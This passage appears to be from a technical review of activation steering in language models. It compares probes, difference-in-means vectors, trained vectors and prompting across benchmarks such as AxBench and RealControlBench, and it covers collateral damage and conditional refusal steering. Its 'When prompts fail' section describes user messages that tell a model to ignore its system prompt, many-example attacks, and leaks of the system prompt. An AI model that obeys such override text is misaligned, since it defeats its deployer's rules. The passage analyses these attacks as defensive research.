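Three results from three models are weak evidence for this. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes −4.8, so its direction could have had an effect that large. The interval for Llama excludes an effect of that size, but the model fell into repetition loops in 13% of cases, both with and without the intervention. The direction may also partly reflect the wording of the pushback. Each model saw each kind of pushback only once per question, so when it gave in once and held firm once on the same question, the two cases always involved different kinds. As a check, the researchers computed a separate direction for each kind, and these all had positive cosine similarities with one another.

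These findings are compatible with those on tool use. Chen and colleagues compared different directions for one property in one model, and the most accurate direction steered it poorly. Aamir and Bin Adil compared differences in means across models. A low AUROC for a difference in means may indicate that a model has no usable direction for a behaviour, even if it is a mistake to choose the direction with the highest AUROC. Aamir and Bin Adil only removed directions, so they did not test whether adding the Qwen2.5-7B direction makes the model give in more often, as it should if the direction controls capitulation.

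### Correlation without use

Steering with the difference in means sometimes fails too, so the geometry of probes can't be the whole explanation. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) studied the realization effect, in which human gamblers and investors tend to take more risk after a paper loss and less after a loss they have settled.

The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whether a gain or loss was still open. They used 756 pairs to compute a difference-in-means direction at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B. This direction separated the two kinds of prompt in new data, including a set written by a different language model. The researchers then steered along it while Gemma chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5.

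The median change was zero at every strength. Average wagers rose by about 12 francs at a strength of −50 and by about 13 at +150, although negative and positive strengths should have opposite effects.

A plausible explanation is that Gemma doesn't use this information when it chooses a wager. Within matched pairs, the difference along the direction had almost no correlation with the difference in wager (0.07) or risk level (0.00). Gemma also seemed barely able to distinguish the two kinds of scenario. When asked to label scenarios as "realized" or "paper", it was right 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Steering changed these labels slightly, raising the share of "realized" answers from 14% to 20% in one direction and lowering it to 12% in the other. Some of these prompts accidentally contained the instruction twice, so these figures are rough.

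The direction may therefore have picked up phrases that describe a closed account, which an activation can contain even if the model does not use them. Before testing a steering vector, researchers could check that changing the property in the prompt changes the model's behaviour predictably. In this study, responses to ordinary prompts depended on the scenario but did not follow the human pattern. For example, settled losses increased wagers, whereas the human findings predict a decrease. It was therefore unclear from the start what effect successful steering should have.

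### Overlapping features

A direction can also fail because it affects other things the model needs. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) examined failures that Liu calls overthinking, in which Llama-3.1-8B reasoned at length and then gave a wrong answer to a medical exam question that it answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts.

A probe distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, while always guessing the more common class would give 66.7%. The paper's abstract gives 71.6% as the balanced accuracy, but the balanced accuracy is 62.3%. A probe that distinguished overthinking from correct answers reached 81.5%.

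Liu tried 29 ways of correcting the errors by steering, using both differences in means and probe weights, at one layer and at several. None reliably improved accuracy on the 1,273 test questions. Steering with vectors for specific types of error lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, and steering along a direction shared by all the errors lowered it by 12.1 points. The same code worked for refusal, so a programming error is unlikely. The probe's confidence that an answer was wrong did not correlate with whether steering helped on that question.

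Liu's main explanation is that the overthinking direction overlaps with directions the model needs to answer questions. About 88% of the vector lay along a general direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. Removing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect on average. The refusal direction, in contrast, was almost perpendicular to the error directions.

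Liu acknowledges that the results fit another explanation equally well, that the direction is a necessary part of correct reasoning. A simpler difficulty is that the vector is the same for every question, while the right answer may be B on one question and D on another. Steering changed between 38% and 56% of answers, and these tended to shift towards a single answer letter. This problem doesn't arise with a refusal vector, because refusing is much the same act whatever the request.

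Timing may also matter. A probe for overthinking scored 54.4% at the end of the prompt, where 50% is chance. Most of the signal appears while the model is writing, so a probe at the end of the answer partly detects a mistake that the model has already made.

A small nonlinear network that computed a different change for each activation raised accuracy by 2.8 points. It corrected 140 answers but made 104 correct ones wrong. This is modest evidence that steering fails partly because a fixed vector is too limited. The probes were still useful without steering. When Liu used one to withhold the 40% of answers it rated least reliable, accuracy on the rest was 72.3%, an improvement of 5.5 points.

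### A signal that others outweigh

A model may use an instruction but give more weight to something else. *Beyond Linear Decodability* offers evidence of this in world action models, which control robots. When given a new instruction in a familiar scene, one such model, OpenWAM, carried out the task from its training 80.9% of the time and the new task 5.1% of the time. According to the paper, two signals compete in the activations: a habit signal P, which marks the object the model usually handles, and an instruction signal I, which marks the object the user names.

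The researchers isolated the instruction signal by giving the model the same image with two instructions. Suppose the model usually picks up object B. If v_A and v_B stand for the appearance of the two objects, the hypothesis predicts these activations:

| Instruction | At object A | At object B |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up A | v_A + I | v_B + P |
| Pick up B | v_A | v_B + P + I |

Subtracting B from A in each row gives

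Δ_A = v_A − v_B − P + I and Δ_B = v_A − v_B − P − I.

Appearance and habit are the same in Δ_A and Δ_B, so they cancel in I = (Δ_A − Δ_B) / 2. At layer 8, the instruction signal had an average length of 3.4, while the remaining difference between the objects had a length of 26.1.

Adding 32 times the instruction signal at the correct object raised OpenWAM's success rate on a set of picking tasks from 3.8% to 53.0%, with no further training. Redirecting the habit signal to the correct object gave 50.8%. Both results suggest that the model's choice depends on competition between the signals. But both interventions require knowing which part of the image shows the correct object, so they are more useful for testing this hypothesis than as practical methods. The multiplier of 32 may also produce activations that the model never encountered in training.

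Training produced a larger improvement. The researchers added linear classifiers at three layers and trained the whole model so that these could pick out the named object. If U is the part of the difference that stays the same under both instructions, a classifier with weights w can succeed on both only if

w · I > |w · U|.

One way to meet this condition is to make the instruction signal larger. Training increased the signal's length from 3.4 to 14.1 while its direction stayed similar (cosine similarity 0.90), and OpenWAM's success rate on a wider set of tasks rose from 5.1% to 65.1%. Making the instruction easier to decode therefore improved instruction following, but the training also changed the layers that use the signal, so the larger signal may not account for the whole gain.

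V-Steer amplifies one instruction and suppresses the other, so its results on conflicts between system and user instructions fit the same explanation. A vector that has no effect at moderate strength may be too weak to overcome a competing signal. Weakness doesn't seem to be the problem with overthinking, where greater strength lowered accuracy.

### Nonlinear computation and the choice of layer

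Even if a weighted sum can read a property from an activation, later layers may respond to that property nonlinearly. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder et al., 2026) tested this on OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, using pairs of tasks with the same question but different instructions, such as giving the comparative or the opposite of an adjective. Linear probes identified the task with over 98% accuracy from the activation at the end of the instruction.

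The researchers then replaced the instruction with a filler token and copied activations from the original instruction into that position. They measured how far this moved the right answer up the model's ranking of possible next tokens. Copying activations at two layers together often helped more than the sum of their separate effects. In a task about whether an animal can fly, for instance, layers 3 and 7 worked especially well together.

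Part of this effect could come from the main measure, which was one divided by the answer's rank. If either layer alone moves the answer from rank 100 to rank 10, the measure rises by 0.09. If both together move it to rank 1, the measure rises by 0.99, even though each layer still improves the rank by a factor of ten. However, Bigoulaeva and colleagues found a similar pattern in the answer's raw score, which avoids this problem.

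Steering one layer may therefore look ineffective because other layers have to change too. The experiment copied whole activations rather than adding vectors, so it supports this idea only indirectly. Góral and colleagues improved honesty more by spreading steering over many layers than by steering at one, but Liu's attempts to steer three or five layers didn't correct medical errors.

Steering can also fail because it is applied at the wrong layer. When Chen and colleagues tried every layer, tool use fell sharply only when they steered near the middle of the network, and in all five models the layers they chose were 45% to 60% of the way through. Bhardwaj and colleagues' failure at layer 0 is therefore weak evidence that task progress can't be steered. The probe worked well there because the camera images already contained information about progress, but later layers may estimate progress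 again from the same images without using the changed value. Walsh and Barkett's main steering results also come from a single layer, so another layer might have worked better.

Chen and colleagues added the probe vector and the difference-in-means vector at the same layer, at the same tokens and with the same length, so only their directions differed. Nonlinear computation and the choice of layer therefore can't easily explain why the probe vector was so much worse at controlling tool use.

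## Does steering work better than asking?

Steering is worth the extra work only if it does something that a written instruction doesn't. A developer who wants JSON can write "answer in JSON" in the prompt, so a steering vector can outperform every other direction in a test and still be less useful than that one sentence.

### What makes a comparison fair

To compare prompting and steering fairly, a researcher should give the prompt and the vector the same target and put similar effort into both. That means trying several wordings of the prompt and tuning the vector's layer and strength on questions that aren't in the final test. The researcher should choose the source of the activations just as carefully, since Ye and colleagues found that changing it alone had a large effect on success.

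The score has to measure output quality as well as compliance, or the strongest vector will score highest by following the instruction while making the rest of the output worse. It also matters whether the steered model is also given the written instruction, because a vector that can't replace a prompt may still improve results when added to one.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from published labels for sparse-autoencoder features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that contained it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary answers for contrast.

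In the detection task, each method had to detect whether a text contained the concept. In the steering task, the model had to work the concept into its answers to ten general requests. The researchers tried 14 strengths for each vector, chose the one that worked best on five of the requests, and scored it on the other five. For prompting, a language model wrote one prompt per concept, which the researchers put before each request.

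A judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it fitted the request and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency).

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but one rated 2, 2 and 0 scores zero. A model that replies "cat cat cat" to every question therefore scores zero, even though it mentions cats.

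The table shows averages over the two models and their layers. LoRA trains small additions to the weights, and LoReFT trains a small, input-dependent change to the activations. ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, trains a single vector for both detection and steering.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | – | 0.676 |
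| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Prompting steered the models best, although nobody had tuned the prompts, and its lead was larger on the 9B model than on the 2B model. On the 2B model, prompting scored 0.698 and ReFT-r1 at layer 10 came close with 0.633. On the 9B model, prompting scored about 1.07, while ReFT-r1 reached 0.630 at best.

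The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Other experiments found the same gap for tool use. Choosing a sparse-autoencoder feature that was better at detection didn't improve steering either. The detection scores are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

Difference in means may have scored low partly because of how Wu, Arora and colleagues built the vectors. Their positive texts contained the concept but no request for it, which was the least effective kind of source in Ye and colleagues' experiments. Also, GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive answers and Gemma wrote the negative ones, in response to different requests, so the vectors may contain differences in style and subject unrelated to the concept.

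*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also criticises the choice of concepts, because labels taken from sparse-autoencoder features are often very specific and are not organised by subject. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) adds that AxBench checks for side effects only in fluency and in how well the answer fits the request, so a vector that made a model less accurate could still score well.

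Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders because many of the feature labels it used were poor. They relabelled features of Gemma-2-9B using the tags people give their posts on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites. With the new labels, steering came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several sites. But they tested only the 50 best matches per site, after removing features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, so their result doesn't show how well typical features steer. Prompting also improved with the new, simpler labels and still scored higher than steering.

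Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that prompting may be an unfair baseline, since developers train models to respond to prompts. This training explains prompting's advantage but doesn't make prompting less relevant to someone choosing a method. Prompting may also work better because every later token can attend to a written instruction, whereas a steering vector changes the activations directly, as *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) notes.

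### Training vectors on preferences

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, tried to close the gap with a better training objective, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS). It uses pairs of answers to the same request x, one with the concept (y_c) and one without it (y). When the vector is added, the answer with the concept should become the more likely of the two:

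Δ₊ = (β / |y_c|) log p(y_c | x, vector added) − (1 / |y|) log p(y | x, vector added).

Dividing by the lengths |y_c| and |y| prevents longer answers from losing simply because they contain more tokens. The weight β is at least 1 and grows when the unsteered model finds the answer with the concept unlikely. A second term, Δ₋, does the reverse. It removes any positive component along the vector from the activations and rewards the model for preferring the ordinary answer. Training then minimises

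−log σ(Δ₊) − log σ(Δ₋).

Bi-directional preference optimisation, the earlier method of this kind, also penalises the vector for moving the model far from its original behaviour. Wu, Yu and colleagues consider this a mistake for steering, because the desired answers are often ones the model would hardly ever give, such as an answer to a programming question that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

Training used 72 pairs per concept. The test also covered two larger models, which were given 100 concepts and longer answers. The table compares prompting against three kinds of steering vector. The ordinary objective trains a vector only to make answers that contain the concept more likely.

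| Model and layer | Prompting | Difference in means | Ordinary objective | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.297 | 0.663 | 0.756 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.178 | 0.568 | 0.606 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.322 | 0.788 | 0.892 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.158 | 0.580 | 0.624 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 1.486 | – | 1.219 | 1.230 |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 24 | 1.547 | – | 1.228 | 1.269 |

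At the better layer of the 9B model, RePS closed about three quarters of the gap between difference in means and prompting. It beat prompting only at layer 10 of the smallest model, and on the 27B model it scored 0.28 points lower than prompting.

The preference objective accounted for less than half of the improvement. A vector trained with the ordinary objective scored 0.788 at layer 20 of the 9B model, while one trained in much the same way had scored 0.024 at that layer in AxBench. Wu, Yu and colleagues searched many more training settings and varied the steering strength during training, which they say made training much more stable. A trained vector's poor score may therefore be due more to how it was trained than to the limits of steering.

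They also tested whether the vectors could keep a concept out of an answer when the request called for it. Prompting scored higher than RePS on every model in this test, with scores of 1.26 to 1.45 against 0.83 to 1.21.

Later steering methods have beaten prompting on some tests. Heyman and Vandeputte trained interventions to imitate the effect of a prompt, with a different strength at each token, and beat prompting on one layer of each Gemma-2 model in AxBench. The steered answers contained the concept more reliably, but on the 2B model they were noticeably less relevant to the request. The method in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) lost to prompting on AxBench but beat it on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models tested. Prompting's lead may therefore be largest on tasks like AxBench's, where the model has to mention a given topic.

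### RealControlBench: five instructions

Most AxBench concepts are topics, so AxBench provides little evidence about instructions such as "answer in JSON". *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it on five instructions that a program can check: write entirely in lower case, write only one sentence, use no commas, end with a question, and end with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!".

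The researchers extracted the vectors by running 100 questions through each model with and without the instruction and reading the activations just before the answer. They then steered the models on 200 other questions. An answer counted as a success only if it passed the program's check and Qwen3-8B judged it a coherent and adequate reply. Qwen3-8B was one of the three models tested, so it also judged its own answers.

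The steered models received a vector but no written instruction, while the prompted models received only the instruction. The table gives the average success rate over the five instructions.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, no instruction | 3.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Written instruction | 95.6% | 90.9% | 89.9% |
| Difference in means | 38.0% | 26.4% | 33.4% |
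| Principal components | 38.2% | 26.0% | 33.1% |
| Linear artificial tomography | 38.0% | 25.9% | 34.0% |
| Linear probe | 39.3% | 28.0% | 30.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder | – | – | 19.2% |
| Inference-time intervention | 3.2% | 1.4% | 0.5% |

These averages are close to the roughly 30% that Stolfo and colleagues reported in 2024 for format instructions that were left out of the prompt. Unlike in AxBench, linear probes did about as well as the difference in means, so a probe's direction isn't always a poor choice for steering.

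The results differ greatly between instructions, which the average does not show. For each instruction, the next table compares the success rate (%) of the best steering method with that of the written instruction.

| Instruction | Qwen: steered | Qwen: written | Llama: steered | Llama: written | Gemma: steered | Gemma: written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case | 89.5 | 97.5 | 82.5 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 88.5 |
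| One sentence | 71.0 | 94.0 | 29.0 | 93.0 | 13.0 | 86.0 |
| No commas | 31.0 | 95.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 63.5 | 92.5 |
| Question at the end | 15.5 | 94.0 | 3.5 | 89.0 | 6.0 | 89.0 |
| "Hope this helps!" at the end | 0.0 | 97.5 | 0.0 | 91.5 | 0.0 | 93.5 |

Steering models to write in lower case worked almost as well as the written instruction on Qwen and Llama, and equally well on Gemma. Steering did not help Qwen end its answers with a question, which it already did 16% of the time without steering. No method ever produced the fixed closing sentence on any model.

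As with JSON, the likely cause of the zeros here is that a constant vector pushes equally hard at every token, so it doesn't signal when to stop answering and add the closing sentence. The results for ending with a question also fit this explanation. Stolfo and colleagues attribute their own failure with closing sentences to averaging, which they say removes the wording, but that can't explain these zeros because every prompt here asked for the same sentence.

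Inference-time intervention failed for another reason. It selects 48 attention heads by probe accuracy. On Qwen, however, the probes for 650 of the 1,152 heads perfectly detected the closing-sentence instruction in the 40 validation examples, so accuracy gave no basis for choosing among those heads. Cai and colleagues suggest that the probes may have detected superficial differences, such as the wording of the instruction.

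The researchers chose each vector's layer and strength using the same 200 questions on which they reported the results, which inflates steering's scores. But the tuning may also have held steering back, because they tried only three layers and five strengths for most methods, and even the weakest setting added a vector about half as long as the activation. The best results for lower case all came from that setting, so a weaker one might have worked better. Neither problem is likely to account for a gap of more than 50 percentage points.

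The benchmark shows that these vectors are poor substitutes for written instructions, but it doesn't test the two together. Stolfo and colleagues found that adding steering to a written format instruction noticeably helped two of four models. Heyman and Vandeputte report that combining the two consistently improved instruction-following accuracy over prompting alone, although some models' answers became less coherent. The combination would have little room to improve results on RealControlBench, because written instructions alone already succeeded at least 86% of the time.

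### RealControlBench: tools and reasoning

In the tool-use tests, a model must decide whether to call a tool, ask the user for missing information, or explain that no suitable tool is available. The researchers built a steering vector for each action and compared the vectors with written instructions.

In longer conversations, the best steering method beat prompting on every model, but only narrowly on Qwen and Gemma. Success rates for steering and prompting were 10.5% and 9.5% on Qwen, 7.0% and 4.7% on Llama, and 1.2% and 1.0% on Gemma. With 600 conversations per model, steering's lead was six conversations on Qwen and one on Gemma. Choosing the best of several steering methods also favours steering when the differences are this small.

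On single requests, Qwen chose the right action slightly more often when steered with a principal component (42.0%) than when prompted (40.5%), but prompting worked far better on Llama and Gemma. The researchers then supplied the missing information or tool and checked whether the model made the correct call. Qwen got both steps right in 16.3% of cases with steering and 24.5% with prompting. The vector stayed on during the second step, so a model steered towards asking a question was still being steered that way when it should have acted on the reply.

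For reasoning, the vectors came from the difference between GPT-5.1's correct solutions to maths problems and the model's own attempts. The researchers chose the settings on 60 separate problems, so this is a fairer test than the one for instructions. On 280 new problems from the same benchmark, Qwen's accuracy rose from 81.4% to 84.3% with a probe vector and fell to 79.3% with a prompt. Gemma's accuracy rose only from 50.4% to 51.1% with a probe vector and fell to 47.9% with a prompt. On Llama, prompting beat steering by one problem.

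The gains didn't carry over reliably to harder competitions. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, one steering method raised Qwen's score from three to eight correct answers, compared with six for prompting. The same method lowered Llama's score from two to one. Because the test has so few problems, these results mainly justify running a larger one.

Prompting was much better at shortening the reasoning. It cut the length by 41.5% on Qwen and 38.4% on Gemma, and lowered accuracy by 3.6 and 4.6 percentage points. No vector cut the length by more than 3.2% on either model. On Llama, a probe vector shortened the reasoning by 22.8%, but accuracy fell from 50.6% to 33.8%. Prompting shortened it by 29.6% and left accuracy at 47.2%.

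In a final test, the models labeled the actions of a computer agent as safe or unsafe. Steering scored slightly higher than prompting on Qwen (48.3% against 46.9%) and Gemma (51.1% against 48.9%), but neither method made the models good at the task. Because 65% of the actions in Qwen's set and 86% in Gemma's were safe, a classifier that labeled every action safe would have been more accurate than either method.

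### When prompts fail

A prompt is text, so other text can contradict it. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this with 20 rules similar to those in IFEval. The system prompt prohibited a behaviour, and the user's message asked for it anyway and told the model to ignore instructions to the contrary. In an example from their conference poster, the behaviour was writing dates in the form YYYY-MM-DD. For comparison, the researchers replaced the system prompt with a vector that suppressed the behaviour.

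On Gemma-3-12B, the vector scored 0.870 and the system prompt 0.427. On the 27B model, the scores were 0.734 and 0.275. Prompts held up worse on the larger models, probably because a model that is better at following instructions is also better at following a user's instruction to ignore the system prompt. The vector doesn't depend on the model obeying a written instruction, so there is no instruction for the user to override.

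Steering's advantage over the system prompt depended on the layer, although the paper describes steering as more robust on all models. On Gemma-2-9B, the vector scored 0.952 at layer 20 but 0.518 at layer 31, below the system prompt's 0.561.

A second attack filled the prompt with example questions whose answers broke the rule. As the number of examples grew, the vector did much better than a system prompt placed before them. But it did only about as well as the same system prompt placed after the user's message. Moving the system prompt there is easy, though the model sometimes revealed the prompt's contents when it was there. Both attacks target written instructions, so they don't show how well a vector would work against a user who tried to counteract it.

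Steering strength can also be adjusted more finely than wording. A developer can raise the strength of a brevity vector in small steps and watch the answers get shorter, whereas there is no obvious step between "be brief" and "be very brief" in a prompt. However, in AxBench every increase in strength made the answers fit the request less well. The best strength also differs between concepts, so each vector needs its own tuning.

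Finally, a steering vector takes up no room in the prompt. According to *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), the steering prompts for AxBench average 93 tokens. Saving 93 tokens matters little for one instruction in a short conversation, but the savings grow with each instruction a developer wants to keep active. Unlike prompting, however, steering requires access to the model's activations.

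## What does steering damage, and can the damage be limited?

A model can apply a written instruction only where it is relevant, but a steering vector usually adds the same numbers to the activation at every token. A large enough vector also pushes activations outside their usual range. For example, adding a perpendicular vector half as long as the activation, roughly the weakest setting for most methods in RealControlBench, turns the activation by 27 degrees and makes it 12% longer. Because each layer rescales its input to a standard size, the extra length shrinks the activation's original components. Later layers then receive inputs unlike those they processed in training.

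Adding the steering vector αv also changes other features. It changes a feature with direction f by α(f · v). With a cosine similarity of 0.3 between the two directions, a strength of 10 shifts the other feature by 3. Some overlap is unavoidable because a model can store more features than its activations have dimensions, which means the feature directions can't all be perpendicular.

Finally, the vector acts even when no change is needed, such as after the model has already switched to lower case. Clamping limits this problem but still edits every token.

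### Variation between inputs

Early papers mostly reported average effects. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) measured effects on individual prompts, using Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat and 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about the models' behaviour. On several sets, the vector moved the model away from the target behaviour for almost half the prompts. For myopic reward, the vector affected two groups of prompts differently. An average can hide such a split, which may be why Panickssery and colleagues saw no change in their multiple-choice score when they added a myopic-reward vector.

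Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Some behaviours were easier to steer when the target answer was option A and others when it was option B, and steering towards "Yes" was generally easier than towards "No". This bias appeared even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the options in the data they used to extract the vectors, so the usual precaution of randomising the options doesn't remove it.

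Steering vectors extracted with one prompt mostly still worked when the prompt had extra instructions, but less well on average. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback because people usually steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't already show.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) examined which behaviours can be steered reliably, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions. For about a third of all prompts, steering lowered the score of the target answer relative to the other answer, even if only slightly. This share ranged from 3% to 50% between sets. A vector with no systematic effect would lower the relative score about half the time, so in the worst sets the vector seems to have had no useful effect rather than a reversed one.

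Steering was more reliable when the activation differences within the training pairs pointed in much the same direction as their average, which is the steering vector. Suppose one pair's activations differ by (5, 0) and another's by (−3, 2). Their average is (1, 1), and its dot product with the second difference is −1, so for a prompt like the second, adding the vector moves the activation slightly away from the behaviour. In the sets that steered well, the activations for the two answers also formed separate clusters along the steering vector. A researcher can check both properties before generating any text, although the evidence linking them to reliable steering comes from one model and one question format.

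*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. The representation could be nonlinear, but the same measurements would also fit a behaviour that is really several behaviours, each with its own direction. Tan and colleagues suggest this second explanation for some of their failures. There may not be one correct direction, since Braun and colleagues found that vectors from different types of prompt worked about equally well, even though their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

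### Strength and text quality

Multiple-choice questions can't show whether steering damages the text a model writes. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) tested steering on summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers. It used difference-in-means vectors to steer the summaries' topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity in 13 Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

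For readability steering, GPT-5 mini rated 250 summaries for faithfulness to the source, fluency and simplicity, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Positive strengths steer towards simpler language and negative ones towards more complex language.

| Strength | Faithfulness | Fluency | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| −1 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
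| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

Steering achieves most of its control over readability with almost no loss of quality, although the researchers describe a trade-off between the two. Simplicity peaks at a strength of 0.5, with no loss of fluency. Beyond 1, more strength damages the summary without making it any simpler. In the other direction, a strength of −1 achieves most of the possible change and lowers faithfulness and fluency by only 0.04 each.

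Sentiment steering was more likely to introduce false claims. In one case, Llama-3.2-1B summarised an article about the airline Finnair. Without steering, it wrote that people had criticised the airline on social media for its handling of an air disaster. When steered towards positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, it wrote that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". These errors are harder to notice than repetition because the text still reads well. At higher strengths, the summaries broke down into repeated words associated with the vector. Larger models tolerated more steering before this happened.

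Toxicity was the hardest property to steer, which the researchers attribute to safety training. It barely changed until the strength reached about 2, and by then the summaries were already badly degraded. Steering for toxicity also made the summaries more negative, while steering for negative sentiment didn't make them more toxic. A simple explanation is that toxic text is usually negative, but negative text often isn't toxic. Overlap between the two directions can't easily explain the difference, because cosine similarity is the same both ways.

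Steering can be weaker if the prompt also asks for the property. With Gemma 3 12B, steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to shift sentiment by 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a strength of 0.5 was enough when the prompt also asked for that sentiment. This seems to be the easiest way to limit the damage, provided the steering strength is reduced. At strengths above 1, adding the prompt made the summaries worse than steering alone did.

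### Knowledge, reasoning and constrained steering

Steering can make a model worse at tasks unrelated to the target. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a vector strongly enough for steering to succeed 30% to 40% of the time lowered Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on short knowledge and reasoning tests by 10% to 20%. RealControlBench also found accuracy losses, for instance when a vector shortened Llama's reasoning. Steering for a harmless aim can also weaken safety behaviour, as V-Steer did on prompts without conflict.

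Nguyen and colleagues try to prevent such losses by limiting how much other features change. For an activation h and its steered replacement x, they define

collateral damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h),

where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over activations from general text. This makes a change expensive along directions in which activations are usually large. Their method, COAST, keeps the activation's length fixed and sets how closely it must align with the target direction. It then searches the activations that meet both conditions for the one with the least damage.

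Suppose activations have two independent entries with mean zero and variances 9 and 0.01. The penalty for a step of 1 is 9 along the first entry but only 0.01 along the second, even though the second step is ten standard deviations long. The measure therefore limits changes to heavily used features but can still allow an activation to move far outside its usual range.

On Qwen2.5-14B, the collateral damage score had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on all six tests. This is weaker evidence for the score than it seems, because the steering strength varied. Stronger steering raises the score and lowers accuracy, so almost any measure of the size of the change would produce a similar correlation.

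Slerp is a better comparison for COAST because it also preserves the activation's length, but rotates the activation straight towards the target without accounting for other features. At the same rate of success, COAST's accuracy was up to 20% higher than ordinary vector addition's. Averaged over all strengths, however, it was within 0.33 percentage points of Slerp's on each of four models. COAST steered more successfully than Slerp on three of the models, by 0.2 to 2.1 points. Most of the improvement over vector addition therefore seems to come from rotating the activation instead of lengthening it. COAST's weighting may still help with mathematical word problems, where COAST was ahead of Slerp on all four models by 0.3 to 2.3 points.

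COAST slows generation by at most 4%. However, the researchers steered only refusal, which is unusually easy to control with one direction, so we don't know how well the method would protect accuracy when steering for format or length.

### Steering only when needed

Another approach is to leave most inputs alone, so that a refusal vector, for example, doesn't also block harmless requests. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a method called CAST that adds the vector only when the prompt meets a condition:

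h' = h + αv if s(h, c) > θ, and h' = h otherwise.

Here c is a condition vector, s measures how closely the activation aligns with it, and θ is a threshold. To find c for harmful requests, the researchers took the principal component that separated 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts from harmless ones. They then searched over the training data to choose the layer, the threshold, and whether to steer when s is above or below θ. The table gives refusal rates in percent on new prompts.

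| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

The method greatly increased refusals of harmful requests and added few refusals of harmless ones. However, the harmless prompts were fairly easy because the training and test sets drew them from the same general collection of instructions. Harmless questions about dangerous subjects would be a harder test of the condition.

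CAST can also combine conditions into rules, such as refusing requests about either hate speech or legal advice, or refusing everything except health questions. Rules that permit only one subject worked better when that subject was very different from the others. CAST doesn't make the vector itself less harmful, so a steered answer can still suffer all the usual damage. It also does little for an instruction such as "answer in JSON" that applies to every request.

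*Beyond Multiple Choice* tested whether to steer at each token instead of each prompt. It did not steer a token if its activation already lay further along the steering direction than that of the average positive example. On Gemma 3 4B, this reduced the loss of quality but also weakened control, especially over readability.

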